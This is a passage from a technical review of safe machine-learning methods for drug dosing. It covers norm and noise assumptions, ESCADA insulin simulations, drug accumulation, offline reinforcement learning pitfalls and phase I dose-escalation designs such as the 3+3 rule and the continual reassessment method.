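Other researchers estimate the norm from data. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) proposed an early method in *PACSBO*, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* adds a safety proof for the complete algorithm. The newer method generates 1,000 random curves that fit the readings so far and bases its bound on the largest norms among them. In a test on 200 curves, the estimate was too low for two. The proof assumes that the true curve's norm comes from the same distribution as the random curves' norms. The paper describes this as a limitation because nobody has access to the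 process that produced the true curve.

The norm of a curve fitted to a finite number of points generally underestimates the norm of the true function. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) therefore measure how quickly the fitted curve's norm levels off as the points get denser, and extrapolate to estimate the true norm. Their method needs noise-free readings at points that are all safe to test, but a patient's readings are noisy and some doses are unsafe.

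*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the norm. The user chooses a random model of possible response curves. The algorithm draws many curves that agree with the data, then uses their lowest and highest values at each point as its interval. The researchers used this method to tune the controller of a real pendulum without a safety violation.

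For insulin, a developer could build such a model from the records of earlier patients. The guarantee would then cover new patients who resemble them, but not someone with an unusual response. This looks like the most promising approach for dosing, because doctors can judge whether a patient is unusual far better than they can estimate a norm. But the general problem remains open. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, still describes safety guarantees as often conservative and dependent on a norm bound and the right model of similarity between points.

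### Noise

ESCADA assumes that the errors in the readings are independent and follow a bell curve with the same known variance at every meal. In the earlier example, the errors had a standard deviation of 20, and a reading of 90 mg/dl gave an interval from 60 to 132. If the model wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 5, the same reading gives an interval from about 81 to 100. If the true response is 120, only the first interval contains it. With the wrong assumption, about 6 in 10 readings would give an interval that misses the true value.

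The scatter can grow with the size of the meal as well as with the dose. If a patient misjudges carbohydrate by 10 percent, the error is 2 g for a 20 g snack and 8 g for an 80 g dinner. At 4 mg/dl per gram, that changes glucose by 8 mg/dl after the snack and 32 mg/dl after the dinner.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, tested noise that grew with the input and produced more extreme values than a bell curve would. A standard safe algorithm made unsafe choices, while theirs did not. Their algorithm draws many samples from a model of the noise and uses the largest as its bound. The standard algorithm assumed a noise level of 0.00001, far below the actual scatter, so the comparison mainly shows the danger of badly underestimating noise. The new algorithm still needs a known norm and a noise model that someone has to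 supply.

### Drift and the safe path

The theorems also assume that the patient's response curve doesn't change. Suppose our patient becomes more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dl instead of 40. The 7 units that used to bring their glucose down to 110 mg/dl now bring it down to 40, but ESCADA still classifies the dose as safe.

Insulin's steady effect on glucose makes a safe path likely, but the first dose still affects how long the algorithm takes to reach the best dose. In the proof, each expansion of the safe set covers at least η ÷ L units, where η is the smallest margin between the response and the safety limits along the path, minus ε.

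Suppose L is 50, ε is 5 and the best dose is 7.9 units. If the patient starts at 7 units, with expected glucose at 148, the smallest margin is 180 − 148 − 5 = 27. Each expansion then covers at least 0.54 units, so two are enough. If the patient starts at 6.4 units, with expected glucose at 172, the margin is only 3 and the bound rises to 25 expansions. This is a worst case, since the margin grows as glucose moves away from the limit. Even so, a first dose well inside the safe range is much more useful than one that is barely safe.

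### The ESCADA simulations

Demirel and colleagues ran their experiments in an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, an FDA-approved model of type 1 diabetes. It uses differential equations to calculate a patient's glucose after a meal and a dose of insulin. The 30 virtual patients were 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children. Each had 30 different meals, with 15 doses per meal, or 13,500 doses in total for each algorithm.

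In the single-meal design, the learner gave 15 doses in a row for the same meal, and each meal was a separate experiment. In the mixed-meal design, it went through all 30 meals before returning to the first, so it could apply what it had learned from one meal to the others.

The researchers also compared two calculators. The untuned one sometimes recommended unsafe doses. They adjusted the other by hand for each patient, so that it almost always supplied a safe first dose. These are the single-meal results:

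| Method | Mean glucose (mg/dl) | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | 144.0 | 6.14% | 14.3% |
| Tuned calculator | 123.7 | 0.21% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling, no safety layer | 119.8 | 2.16% | 4.6% |
| TACO, no safety layer | 121.7 | 1.75% | 4.9% |
| Safe Thompson sampling, untuned calculator | 121.6 | 0.29% | 3.1% |
| ESCADA, untuned calculator | 122.2 | 0.31% | 1.5% |
| Safe Thompson sampling, tuned calculator | 117.1 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
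| ESCADA, tuned calculator | 116.1 | 0.07% | 0.2% |

With the untuned calculator, only the virtual children had low readings, which followed 18.4 percent of their doses. When ESCADA started from the same calculator, the children's rate fell to 0.9 percent, and no adult or adolescent had a low reading.

Demirel and colleagues report that ESCADA often recovered from an unsafe first dose, which is encouraging, but their theorem does not guarantee it. If every initial dose leaves expected glucose above 180 and the confidence intervals are correct, no new dose can pass the upper check, so the safe set cannot grow. Either some of the initial doses were safe, or the simulated algorithm was less strict than the theorem requires.

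With a tuned calculator, ESCADA cut low readings by about two-thirds and brought average glucose closer to the target of 112.5. It also produced a few high readings, all in children, where the tuned calculator alone had none. Overall, 0.27 percent of readings were out of range with ESCADA and 0.21 percent with the tuned calculator alone. ESCADA's result is arguably better because low glucose is the more urgent danger.

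The best results therefore depended on careful tuning beforehand. Researchers can try many settings in a simulator without hurting anyone, but finding good settings in a real patient means trying doses, and doing that safely is the problem the algorithm is supposed to solve.

### How much did the safety layer add?

The mixed-meal results give a different picture. ESCADA and safe Thompson sampling started from the untuned calculator here.

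| Method | Mean glucose (mg/dl) | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB, logarithmic reward | 124.1 | 26.18% | 17.9% |
| GP-UCB, exponential reward | 103.7 | 28.73% | 8.0% |
| GP-UCB, reward −\|y − T\| | 111.0 | 6.48% | 2.2% |
| Thompson sampling, no safety layer | 112.4 | 1.07% | 0.3% |
| TACO, no safety layer | 113.7 | 0.10% | 0.6% |
| Safe Thompson sampling | 116.5 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
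| ESCADA | 116.9 | 0.05% | 0.6% |

Out of 13,500 doses, TACO caused about 14 low readings and ESCADA about 7, and each had about 80 high ones. The rates of low readings differ by only 0.05 percentage points, while the standard deviation between patients was 0.2 points. These results cannot show that the safety layer made TACO safer in this design, but the layer did raise total regret.

The layer helped much more in the single-meal design, where it cut low readings from about 236 to 42, probably because each meal began with little information and so a larger share of the doses were early guesses. In the mixed-meal design, the first pass through 30 meals already gave the model a lot of information about the patient. The layer also cut low readings from about 144 to 9 for Thompson sampling with mixed meals, because a random draw can land far from the target.

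A safety layer is most useful in the first days of treatment. An average over 450 doses per patient can hide this benefit, so researchers should report results for the first few doses separately.

### The comparison with a clinician

Demirel and colleagues also compared ESCADA with one clinical dietician at a hospital in Istanbul. For each of five virtual adults, the dietician received 20 examples of a meal, a dose and the resulting glucose, then recommended doses for 20 new meals. ESCADA received the same examples. Its doses kept glucose closest to the target, and the dietician did slightly worse than the calculator.

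The comparison shows that estimating a dose-response curve from 20 rows of numbers is hard, and a Gaussian process is well suited to that task. A dietician normally has other information, and can ask what the patient ate, whether they exercised and why a reading looks odd. One dietician also cannot represent clinicians in general. The test provides little evidence about preventing hypoglycemia, because in the main single-meal experiment the virtual adults had no low readings even with the untuned calculator.

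### What the simulations left out

Several assumptions that could fail in a real patient were true by design in the simulation. The virtual patients ate exactly what the software assumed they would and took their insulin directly before eating. Their underlying characteristics stayed the same, and a dose at one meal did not affect the next. Only the amount of carbohydrate and the starting glucose varied from meal to meal.

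The next table uses the calculator's arithmetic to show how some everyday events would affect our patient. The plan is 7 units for a 60 g breakfast with a starting glucose of 150, which should bring glucose to 110.

| Event | Expected glucose (mg/dl) |
|---|---|
| The patient leaves 20 g of carbohydrate uneaten | 30 |
| Exercise makes each unit of insulin 20 percent stronger | 54 |
| Illness makes each unit 20 percent weaker | 166 |
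| A faulty sensor shows 150 before the meal when glucose is really 110 | 70 |
| The patient enters 80 g by mistake and takes 9 units | 30 |

If the patient injects insulin and then misses the meal, the formula gives a value below zero, which means a medical emergency. Unrecorded events also distort what the algorithm learns, so it may recommend too much insulin after an illness has passed.

The experiments also relied on one glucose reading, 150 minutes after the meal. Mealtime insulin can keep working for longer than that, so a patient's glucose could be 85 mg/dl at the reading and below 70 an hour later, and the simulation would still count the dose as safe.

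Ten virtual adults are also a small sample. Even if ten real adults were chosen at random and none had a low reading, up to 26 percent of all adults could still have one under the same conditions, at 95 percent confidence.

Developers should add missed meals, exercise and sensor faults to simulations before testing an algorithm on patients. They also need to protect against wrong entries, because ESCADA certifies a dose only for the context it receives. Nine units may be safe for an 80 g breakfast but unsafe if the patient has eaten only 60 g. The software could ask for confirmation when an entry is unusual for that patient, and limit how far a dose can depart from what they normally take.

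## What changes when doses accumulate and effects are delayed?

ESCADA and SALE-LTS treat each meal as unaffected by earlier doses. This works only if little insulin is still active when the patient next eats, or if the software corrects for what is left. The dose calculator does this by subtracting insulin on board from the new dose. If it ignored the 2 active units in the earlier example, the patient's glucose would end at 30 mg/dl instead of 110.

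With many other drugs, much of each dose is still in the body when the patient takes the next one. Today's reading then reflects several days of doses, so a bandit model, which links each reading to one dose, learns the wrong relationship between dose and response.

### How doses add up

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of it. Suppose the half-life is 24 hours and the patient takes the same dose every day. Right after the first dose, the body holds one dose. After the second it holds 1 + ½ = 1.5 doses, and after the third 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. The total approaches two doses, because at that level the body removes one dose a day, which is as much as the patient takes. The patient reaches 50, 75 and 87.5 percent of the final level after one, two and three doses. If the effect follows the drug level, the effect builds up at the same rate.

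*Oral delivery of peptides and proteins* gives the general formula for the final level, as a multiple of the level after a single dose:

R = 1 ÷ (1 − e^(−kτ))

Here τ is the time between doses and k is 0.693 divided by the half-life. The two forms of warfarin have half-lives of 32 and 43 hours, so with daily tablets they build up to about 2.5 and 3.1 times their levels after one tablet.

The formula assumes that each dose behaves the same way however much drug is already present. *Upholding or Breaking the Law of Superposition in Pharmacokinetics* calls such drugs linear and gives an example in which each dose adds 20 mg per liter and a quarter of that remains eight hours later. Doses every eight hours then produce peaks of 20, 25 and 26.25 mg per liter.

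Drugs can build up faster than their half-life suggests. In *First‐in‐human safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics and pilot food‐effect study*, six volunteers took a candidate malaria drug once a day for three days. Its half-life was 19.7 hours, so simple addition predicts that exposure on day 3 would be about 1.6 times that on day 1, but the measured ratio was 2.13.

### Why daily increases overshoot

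Suppose a drug with a 24-hour half-life lowers fasting glucose. Without it, the patient's glucose is 210 mg/dl. Each unit taken daily eventually lowers glucose by 10 mg/dl, so the patient needs 10 units a day to reach a target of 110. The clinician starts at 5 units a day and raises the daily dose by 5 units every day until the morning reading is at or below the target.

| Day | Dose (units) | Glucose the next morning (mg/dl) | Where glucose would settle on this dose (mg/dl) |
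|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 185 | 160 |
| 2 | 10 | 148 | 110 |
| 3 | 15 | 104 | 60 |
| 4 | 15 | 82 | 60 |
| 5 | 15 | 71 | 60 |
| 6 | 15 | 65 | 60 |

On day 2 the patient was already taking the right dose, but most of its effect had yet to appear. The next morning's reading was 148, so the rule raised the dose again. It then stopped at 15 units, and three days later the patient was hypoglycemic even though the dose hadn't changed since.

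A bandit algorithm would record that 15 units leave glucose at 104. ESCADA could certify that dose as safe and use it to certify larger ones. Later readings would correct the estimate, but only as the patient's glucose fell.

The remedy is to wait until most of a dose's effect has appeared before changing the dose again. After n half-lives on a new dose, a fraction (½)ⁿ of the change has yet to appear. The clinician has to wait 3.3 half-lives to see 90 percent of the effect, and *Oral delivery of peptides and proteins* puts the time to a steady level at about 4 to 5 half-lives. If the clinician in the example had waited four days between increases, the readings would have been 163 after four days on 5 units and 113 after four days on 10, which is close enough to the target to stop increasing the dose.

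The US label for the long-acting insulin degludec, A-S Medication Solutions' *TRESIBA (insulin degludec) injection, for subcutaneous use* (2024), recommends waiting 3 to 4 days between dose increases. According to the manufacturer's page, NovoMedLink's *The Tresiba® (insulin degludec) molecule is different by design*, the drug also takes 3 to 4 days to reach steady state, defined as more than 90 percent of its final level. The slower form of warfarin takes about six days, or 3.3 half-lives, to reach about 90 percent of its final level, which fits the weekly INR checks at the start of treatment.

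The waiting rule applies to increases. A patient with low glucose needs the dose reduced immediately, and even then the drug already in the body takes days to clear.

### Effects that arrive after the drug has gone

Some drugs act through a slow process, so the effect peaks long after the drug level does. Chemotherapy, for example, often damages the bone marrow, which makes new white blood cells. The cells already in the blood survive for a while, so the count of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, falls later.

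*Adaptive dosing in rxode2* (Fidler, 2026) simulated the cancer drug docetaxel, given as a one-hour infusion every three weeks. In a typical patient, the neutrophil count fell from about 5,050 per cubic millimeter to 504 on day 10 and recovered before the next infusion. A blood test on day 21 would show that the next infusion could go ahead, but not how low the count had been.

Fidler then simulated 50 patients on the same fixed schedule. Nine of the 300 infusions fell on a day when the count was below 1,500, the label's threshold for withholding the drug. In four patients, the count stayed below 500 for more than a week during at least one cycle. The label calls for reducing the dose in that case from 100 to 75 mg per square meter of body surface, and then to 55 if it happens again. A clinician following these rules has to know how the patient responded throughout the cycle, as well as the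 count on the day of treatment.

Harm can also appear in a different organ. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) models a drug's concentration in the blood and the kidneys, along with total exposure. In this model, a standard control method aimed at the treatment target raised the blood concentration quickly, and the concentration in the kidneys later became toxic.

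### Putting the drug level into the state

A Markov decision process can handle carryover if its state includes the drug already in the body. For the glucose drug above, let m be the amount left each morning before the next dose. If the patient takes d units, the amount the next morning is

m′ = (m + d) ÷ 2

and glucose is 210 − 10 × m′. A learner that knows m can see on day 3 that 15 units will eventually be too much. It can also see a faster way to the target. A first dose of 20 units followed by 10 a day would bring glucose to 110 by the next morning. Doctors call this a loading dose. It is risky when they don't know the patient's sensitivity. If each unit really lowered glucose by 15 mg/dl, the same first dose would bring glucose to 60.

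The learner usually can't observe the whole state. This makes the problem a *partially observed* Markov decision process, in which the learner must infer the hidden part of the state from past doses and measurements. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) gives an example in which the state consists of normal cells, tumor cells, immune cells and the drug concentration in the blood. The learner is rewarded for preserving normal cells but observes only the other three quantities.

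The half-life in a given patient is often unknown too. Suppose glucose falls by 25 mg/dl, from 210 to 185, in the 24 hours after a first dose of 5 units. If the half-life is 24 hours, half of the effect has appeared and glucose will settle at 160 on this dose. If the half-life is 48 hours, only 29 percent has appeared and glucose will settle at about 125. Raising the dose to 10 units would eventually lower glucose to 110 with the shorter half-life and to about 39 with the longer one.

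### Updating a model for one patient

Bayes' rule tells the learner how far each new reading should shift its belief:

P(θ | all readings) ∝ P(new reading | θ) × P(θ | earlier readings)

The symbol θ stands for the patient's unknown characteristics, here the half-life and the sensitivity to the drug, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the two explanations are equally likely after the first reading, the patient stays on 5 units, and readings scatter with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dl. The next three readings are 167, 155 and 146. The expected readings were 173, 166 and 163 for a half-life of 24 hours, and almost exactly the observed values for 48 hours. The probability of the 48-hour explanation therefore rises from 50 to 73 percent, which is far from certain but more than enough reason not to give 10 units.

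*Model-informed precision dosing* applies this idea with pharmacokinetic models, equations for how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Researchers first fit a model to earlier patients to find its typical parameter values and how much they vary between patients. Software then uses a few blood samples to adjust the model to the new patient and simulates several doses. The clinician picks one that should reach the target.

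Doctors commonly adjust doses of tacrolimus, which prevents the immune system from rejecting a transplanted kidney. They take two or three blood samples, estimate the patient's total exposure between doses, and choose a new dose by predicting the exposure it would produce. In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) simulated patients whose bodies removed tacrolimus less efficiently at high concentrations. They found that a model can predict exposure well at the current dose but badly at one the patient hasn't taken.

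| Model | Median error at the current dose | Median error at a new dose |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, correct equations | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| Bayesian, wrongly assuming removal in proportion to concentration | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| Earlier neural network, trained on single visits | 11.9% | 60.4% |
| New neural network, trained on pairs of visits at different doses | 10.0% | 13.2% |

A doctor would hardly notice a problem when checking the wrong Bayesian model against the patient's current samples, so dose-adjustment software needs testing on patients whose dose has changed. In a test on 32 real transplant recipients, the new neural networks predicted exposure at the next visit better than Bayesian estimation did.

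### Choosing a dose for what it reveals

*Dual control* means choosing a dose both for its immediate effect and for the information it will provide about the patient. Suppose a patient with a blood glucose of 180 mg/dl needs a correction dose of insulin, and their correction factor is equally likely to be 30 or 50 mg/dl per unit. The target is 112.5 mg/dl, and meter readings have a standard deviation of 15 mg/dl.

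| Dose (units) | Glucose if the factor is 30 or 50 (mg/dl) | Average distance from target (mg/dl) | Chance of guessing the wrong factor afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 139.5 or 112.5 | 13.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 120 or 80 | 20 | 9% |
| 3 | 90 or 30 | 52.5 | 2% |

For this correction alone, 1.35 units is best. A dose of 2 units raises the average distance from the target by 6.5 mg/dl but halves the chance of a wrong guess. A wrong guess matters later, because a clinician who mistakes a factor of 50 for 30 would give 2.25 units next time and bring the patient's glucose to 67.5 mg/dl. If the patient will need many more corrections, 2 units may be the better choice. A dose of 3 units would provide more information, but it could cause an emergency, so the safety limit has to rule it out first.

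ESCADA's selection rule doesn't consider how useful a reading will be for later doses.

Exact dual control is rarely practical. With ten possible doses and ten possible readings, each decision has 100 branches, so a sequence of six decisions has a trillion. Researchers have worked for decades on the wider problem of controlling drug levels under uncertainty. *Fractional Calculus in Pharmacokinetics* (2019) cites papers on it from 1983 and 1994.

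A related method chooses experiments by how much they would improve a later decision. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to a model of an oral drug whose concentration must stay between an effective level and a toxic one. An experiment that precisely estimates the absorption rate is of little use if the choice of dose depends mainly on how fast the patient eliminates the drug.

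### Planning six cycles of chemotherapy

*Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2020) combined Bayesian updating with reinforcement learning to dose paclitaxel, a drug for lung cancer. Patients receive it every three weeks for six cycles. Doctors grade the fall in neutrophils from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening). Grade 0 is also undesirable, because patients whose neutrophils don't fall tend to die sooner, which suggests that the dose was too weak. Dosing paclitaxel is therefore a leveling problem, with grades 1 to 3 as the safe range.

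The learner's state contains the patient's age, sex, neutrophil count before treatment, and grade in every earlier cycle. It earns 1 point for grades 1 to 3, −1 for grade 0 and −2 for grade 4. To plan ahead, it adds up the points for the remaining cycles, with later ones counting less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.5, a dose that leads to grade 3 now and grade 4 next time scores 1 − 1 = 0, while one that leads to grade 2 both times scores 1.5. The return therefore accounts for damage that builds up over several cycles.

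Before treatment, the algorithm practices on virtual patients. It builds a tree of possible doses and outcomes and explores the branch with the highest value of

q(s, d) + ε × √N(s) ÷ (N(s, d) + 1)

Here q is the average return so far from dose d in state s, N(s) is the number of times the algorithm has visited that state, and N(s, d) is the number of times it has tried that dose there. The second term favors doses with few trials. When the algorithm recommends a dose for a real patient, ε is zero, so all the exploration happens in simulation.

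During treatment, the algorithm represents the patient as a large set of possible patients, each with a weight. After every blood test, it raises the weights of the possible patients whose predicted results were close to the measured result. It then searches the tree again, using this weighted set instead of the general population.

Maier and colleagues compared several methods on 1,000 virtual patients. Even without the individual updates, reinforcement learning produced far fewer cases of grades 0 and 4 than standard dosing. With a common Bayesian method that keeps only the most likely version of the patient, grade 4 became more frequent from cycle to cycle. Methods that kept the whole set of possible versions brought more and more patients into the target range.

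Predicting only the most likely outcome of a dose leaves out the risk of the worst one. Suppose two doses are both most likely to result in grade 3, so this prediction can't distinguish them. The higher dose has a 20 percent chance of grade 4 and a 10 percent chance of grade 0, while the lower dose has a 5 percent chance of grade 4 and a 30 percent chance of grade 0. One of Maier and colleagues' methods gives grade 4 a weight of ⅔ and grade 0 a weight of ⅓. The weighted risk is 0.17 for the higher dose and 0.13 for the lower one, so the lower dose is preferable under this method.

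The combined method did about as well as Bayesian updating that planned only one cycle ahead, so this test doesn't show that long-range planning helped. The simulation also left out patients who stop treatment, other side effects and other drugs. *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies* (De Carlo, Tosca and Magni, 2025) applied a similar combination to givinostat, a drug for a blood disease in which platelets, white cells and red cells all have to return to normal.

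### Staying safe between visits

A patient can be safe at every visit and still come to harm in between, as the fall in neutrophils on day 10 shows. Wang and colleagues therefore let their algorithm choose both the treatment and the time until the next visit. There can be at most K visits, and the patient must stay safe throughout:

P(the patient is safe at every moment from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − α

No one can check every moment, so the algorithm applies a stricter limit at each visit:

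g(x) + L × D ≤ 0

Here x is the patient's state, and g(x) is negative when the patient is safe. D bounds how far the state could move before the next visit, and L bounds how fast g can change with the state. Suppose blood lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol per liter and could rise by at most 0.5 an hour. Lactate must then be below 5.5 at a visit if the next one is 6 hours later, and below 2.5 if it is 12 hours later, so a patient close to the limit needs to be seen again sooner.

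The stricter limit must hold at each visit with probability 1 − ε, where ε is at most α ÷ (2K). The factor of 2 is there because the patient may either fail the check or change by more than D allows. With eight visits and α at 5 percent, ε is at most about 0.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built from one patient's intensive care records. The algorithm controlled oxygen, intravenous fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for 96 hours. A run counted as safe if lactate stayed below 8.5 from hour 20 onward. With eight visits, the results over 500 runs per method were:

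| Learning method | Safe runs, adaptive timing | Safe runs, equal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (has a safety limit) | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO (has a safety limit) | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC (no safety limit) | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO (no safety limit) | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Adaptive timing worked well only with a safety limit, and the size of the gain depends heavily on the setup. In a second simulator, based on groups of similar patients, every method tested stayed below 8.5 with either kind of timing. The CPO result was also sensitive to the limit used in training, and at ten visits its safety rate dropped for some settings.

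The experiments don't test the theorem directly, because the researchers replaced its changing margin with a constant one to keep training stable. They also acknowledge that 8.5 is a permissive limit for lactate, since doctors consider levels above 2 abnormal and link levels above 4 to significantly higher mortality. The guarantee covers the finished policy but not the learning period, so it doesn't solve safe exploration.

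### Learning from old records

An algorithm can also learn from records of past treatment, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. No patient receives an experimental dose during training, and hospitals already have the data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind. Only three had tested their algorithm prospectively in patients, and 45 had evaluated it only on old records.

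Old records can mislead because doctors choose doses for reasons the records may not include. Suppose a high dose, compared with a low one, reduces deaths from 40 to 30 percent among severely ill patients and from 10 to 5 percent among mildly ill ones. Doctors give the high dose to 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones, and the low dose to the rest. Of the 100 patients on the high dose, 25 die, compared with 16 of the 100 on the low dose. If the records don't show severity, the high dose appears to increase deaths even though it reduces them in both groups.

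Titration creates the same problem. A patient who eliminates a drug twice as fast needs twice the dose to reach the same drug level, so in the records, doubling the dose seems to have no effect. A model that learns this pattern could recommend a dangerous increase. Maurel and colleagues simulated records in which fast eliminators were more likely to get the high dose. When doses were assigned this way instead of randomly, an existing neural model's error on new dosing schedules rose from 14.4 to 32.4 percent. Their own model, which keeps the drug separate from the patient's characteristics, had a smaller rise, from 10.9 to 12.3 percent.

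Doses that doctors rarely tried are another danger. Suppose ten unusual doses are equally good, each appears once in the records, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, the best-looking dose will seem about 23 points better than it is, and an algorithm that picks the highest score will choose it. Some offline methods reduce this risk by lowering their estimates for rare choices, which keeps them closer to what doctors already do but prevents them from discovering that an untried dose would have been better.

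Sorting records into equal time intervals also causes errors. Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but many algorithms expect regular steps, so researchers often sort the data this way, as Frost and colleagues found in 43 of the 50 studies. Suppose a nurse measures glucose of 250 at 2:10 p.m. and increases the insulin at 2:20. With two-hour intervals, the usual method pairs the increase with readings from noon to 2 p.m. and treats the 250 as its result, so more insulin appears to raise glucose. In real intensive care records, this reversal affected over 70 percent of the cases where a reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same interval. Averaging the readings within an interval also hides dangerous readings, since 50 and 150 average to a safe 100.

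Frost and colleagues ran a trial with 30 virtual patients in the UVA/Padova simulator. They trained three algorithms on the original irregular data and on versions grouped into intervals of 10 minutes, 2 hours and 4 hours. Grouping the data cut performance by up to 60 percent. With 4-hour intervals, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from.

The usual check on old records didn't reveal the problem because it used the same distorted data. For algorithms trained on 2-hour and 4-hour data, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved. With the original timing, the predictions were fairly accurate. The simulated decision times were random, whereas real staff check on patients more often when they are unwell, so the effect could be larger or smaller in hospitals. A simple remedy is for developers to keep the original times and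 use a method that allows for unequal gaps.

### When the patient changes

Even a good model goes out of date when a patient's insulin needs change. The degludec label from A-S Medication Solutions warns that patients may need a different dose after changes in exercise, meals, or kidney or liver function, or during an acute illness. Weight gain or loss can also change how much insulin a patient needs.

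Suppose the patient on the glucose drug takes 10 units a day and is stable at 110 mg/dl. Their kidneys then weaken, and the body clears the drug a third more slowly. The average drug level eventually rises by half, so the drug lowers glucose by 150 mg/dl instead of 100, and glucose settles near 60. The half-life also rises from 24 to 36 hours, so the clinician must wait six days instead of four to see the effect of a dose change.

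A learner can adapt by giving old readings less weight or dropping them. Suppose the patient becomes more sensitive to the drug, and glucose on the same dose falls by 2 mg/dl a day. Daily readings scatter with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dl, and the learner estimates current glucose by averaging the most recent ones.

| Readings kept | Random error (mg/dl) | Error from drift (mg/dl) | Combined error (mg/dl) |
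|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7 | 2 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 19 | 19.3 |

If the true value is now 91, the average of 20 readings is about 110, with a two-standard-error interval of 103 to 117. That interval is narrow but lies entirely above the true value, which is the dangerous direction. With six readings, the estimate is 96 and the interval, 84 to 108, contains the true value.

Forgetting old readings can make the learner too cautious when the patient is stable. If a dose leaves glucose at 85, six readings give a lower bound of 73, which is above the safety limit of 70. If the learner keeps only three readings, the lower bound falls to 68, and it can no longer certify a dose that the patient may have taken safely for months.

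A cautious starting assumption involves a similar tradeoff. In *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring*, Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues (2026) studied an algorithm that learns when patients at home need closer monitoring. Its starting assumption is given the weight of n₀ observations. If that assumption is that patients improve 80 percent of the time and n₀ is 100, then 100 real observations showing improvement 60 percent of the time lower the estimate only to 70 percent. The paper proves that a large enough n₀ keeps the algorithm at least as cautious as the best policy throughout learning, with high probability. But a large n₀ also makes the algorithm slow to adapt, and the proof assumes that the true rates stay the same.

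A dosing learner should let evidence that a dose is safe expire fairly quickly, and keep evidence of a low glucose reading for longer. It also shouldn't rely on glucose readings alone to detect a change. A new kidney test, a fever or a large change in weight is a reason to widen the model's uncertainty at once, before the patient's glucose falls.

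## How do trials find a dose by learning across patients?

Researchers first test a new drug in people in a phase I trial. They give a few patients a low dose and use those patients' reactions to choose the dose for the next few. This process is called dose escalation, and statisticians were writing safe learning rules for it 25 years before SafeOpt.

Most of these rules come from cancer research. *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities* (2020) puts the usual size of such a trial at 10 to 50 patients. According to Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, participants typically have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments. Each takes the drug for one cycle, usually three to six weeks, and doctors record whether a dose-limiting toxicity occurred, meaning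 a side effect too serious to accept. It takes months or years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so these trials have traditionally looked only at toxicity. They aim for the maximum tolerated dose γ, defined by

P(toxic reaction at dose γ) = θ

The target θ is commonly between 20 and 33 percent. Researchers set it higher when the reaction is reversible and lower when it could be fatal.

### One dose for a whole group

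Unlike titration, dose escalation usually gets only one yes-or-no outcome from each patient. The next patient benefits from that outcome, and the trial ends with a single dose for everyone.

Norris (2025) objects in *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* that this dose is an arbitrary point in the range of doses patients can tolerate. If ten patients have limits of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 mg, and the target is 30 percent, the maximum tolerated dose is 40 mg. That dose harms three of the ten, while six others could have taken more. A trial could instead use titration to look for each patient's own limit.

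### The 3+3 rule

In the oldest common design, which needs no computer, doctors treat three patients at one dose. If none has a toxic reaction, the next three patients get the next higher dose. If one has a reaction, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors raise it only if all three tolerate it. If two or more patients at a dose have reactions, doctors stop raising the dose and usually recommend the one below.

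If a dose harms a fraction p of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| True rate of toxic reactions | Chance of moving to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The trial escalates from a dose that harms half of all patients about one time in six. It also stops 29 percent of the time at a dose that harms only one in five, which may leave later patients with too little of the drug.

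Norris ranked possible trial results by how safe they show the drug to be, and found another flaw in the 3+3 rule. The rule can recommend a lower dose after evidently safer results than it does after less safe ones.

### Fitting a curve to all the results

The 3+3 rule uses only the results at the current dose. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* explains that the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, instead uses every result so far. Before the trial, researchers guess the toxicity rate at each dose. In a common version, they then raise all the guesses to the same power a, which they estimate from the results.

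Suppose the guesses for four doses are 12, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and the target is 30 percent. With a = 1, the estimates equal the guesses, so the third dose is on target. If early patients react badly and a falls to 0.7, the estimates become 23, 32, 43 and 53 percent. The second dose is now closest to the target, even if nobody has taken it yet.

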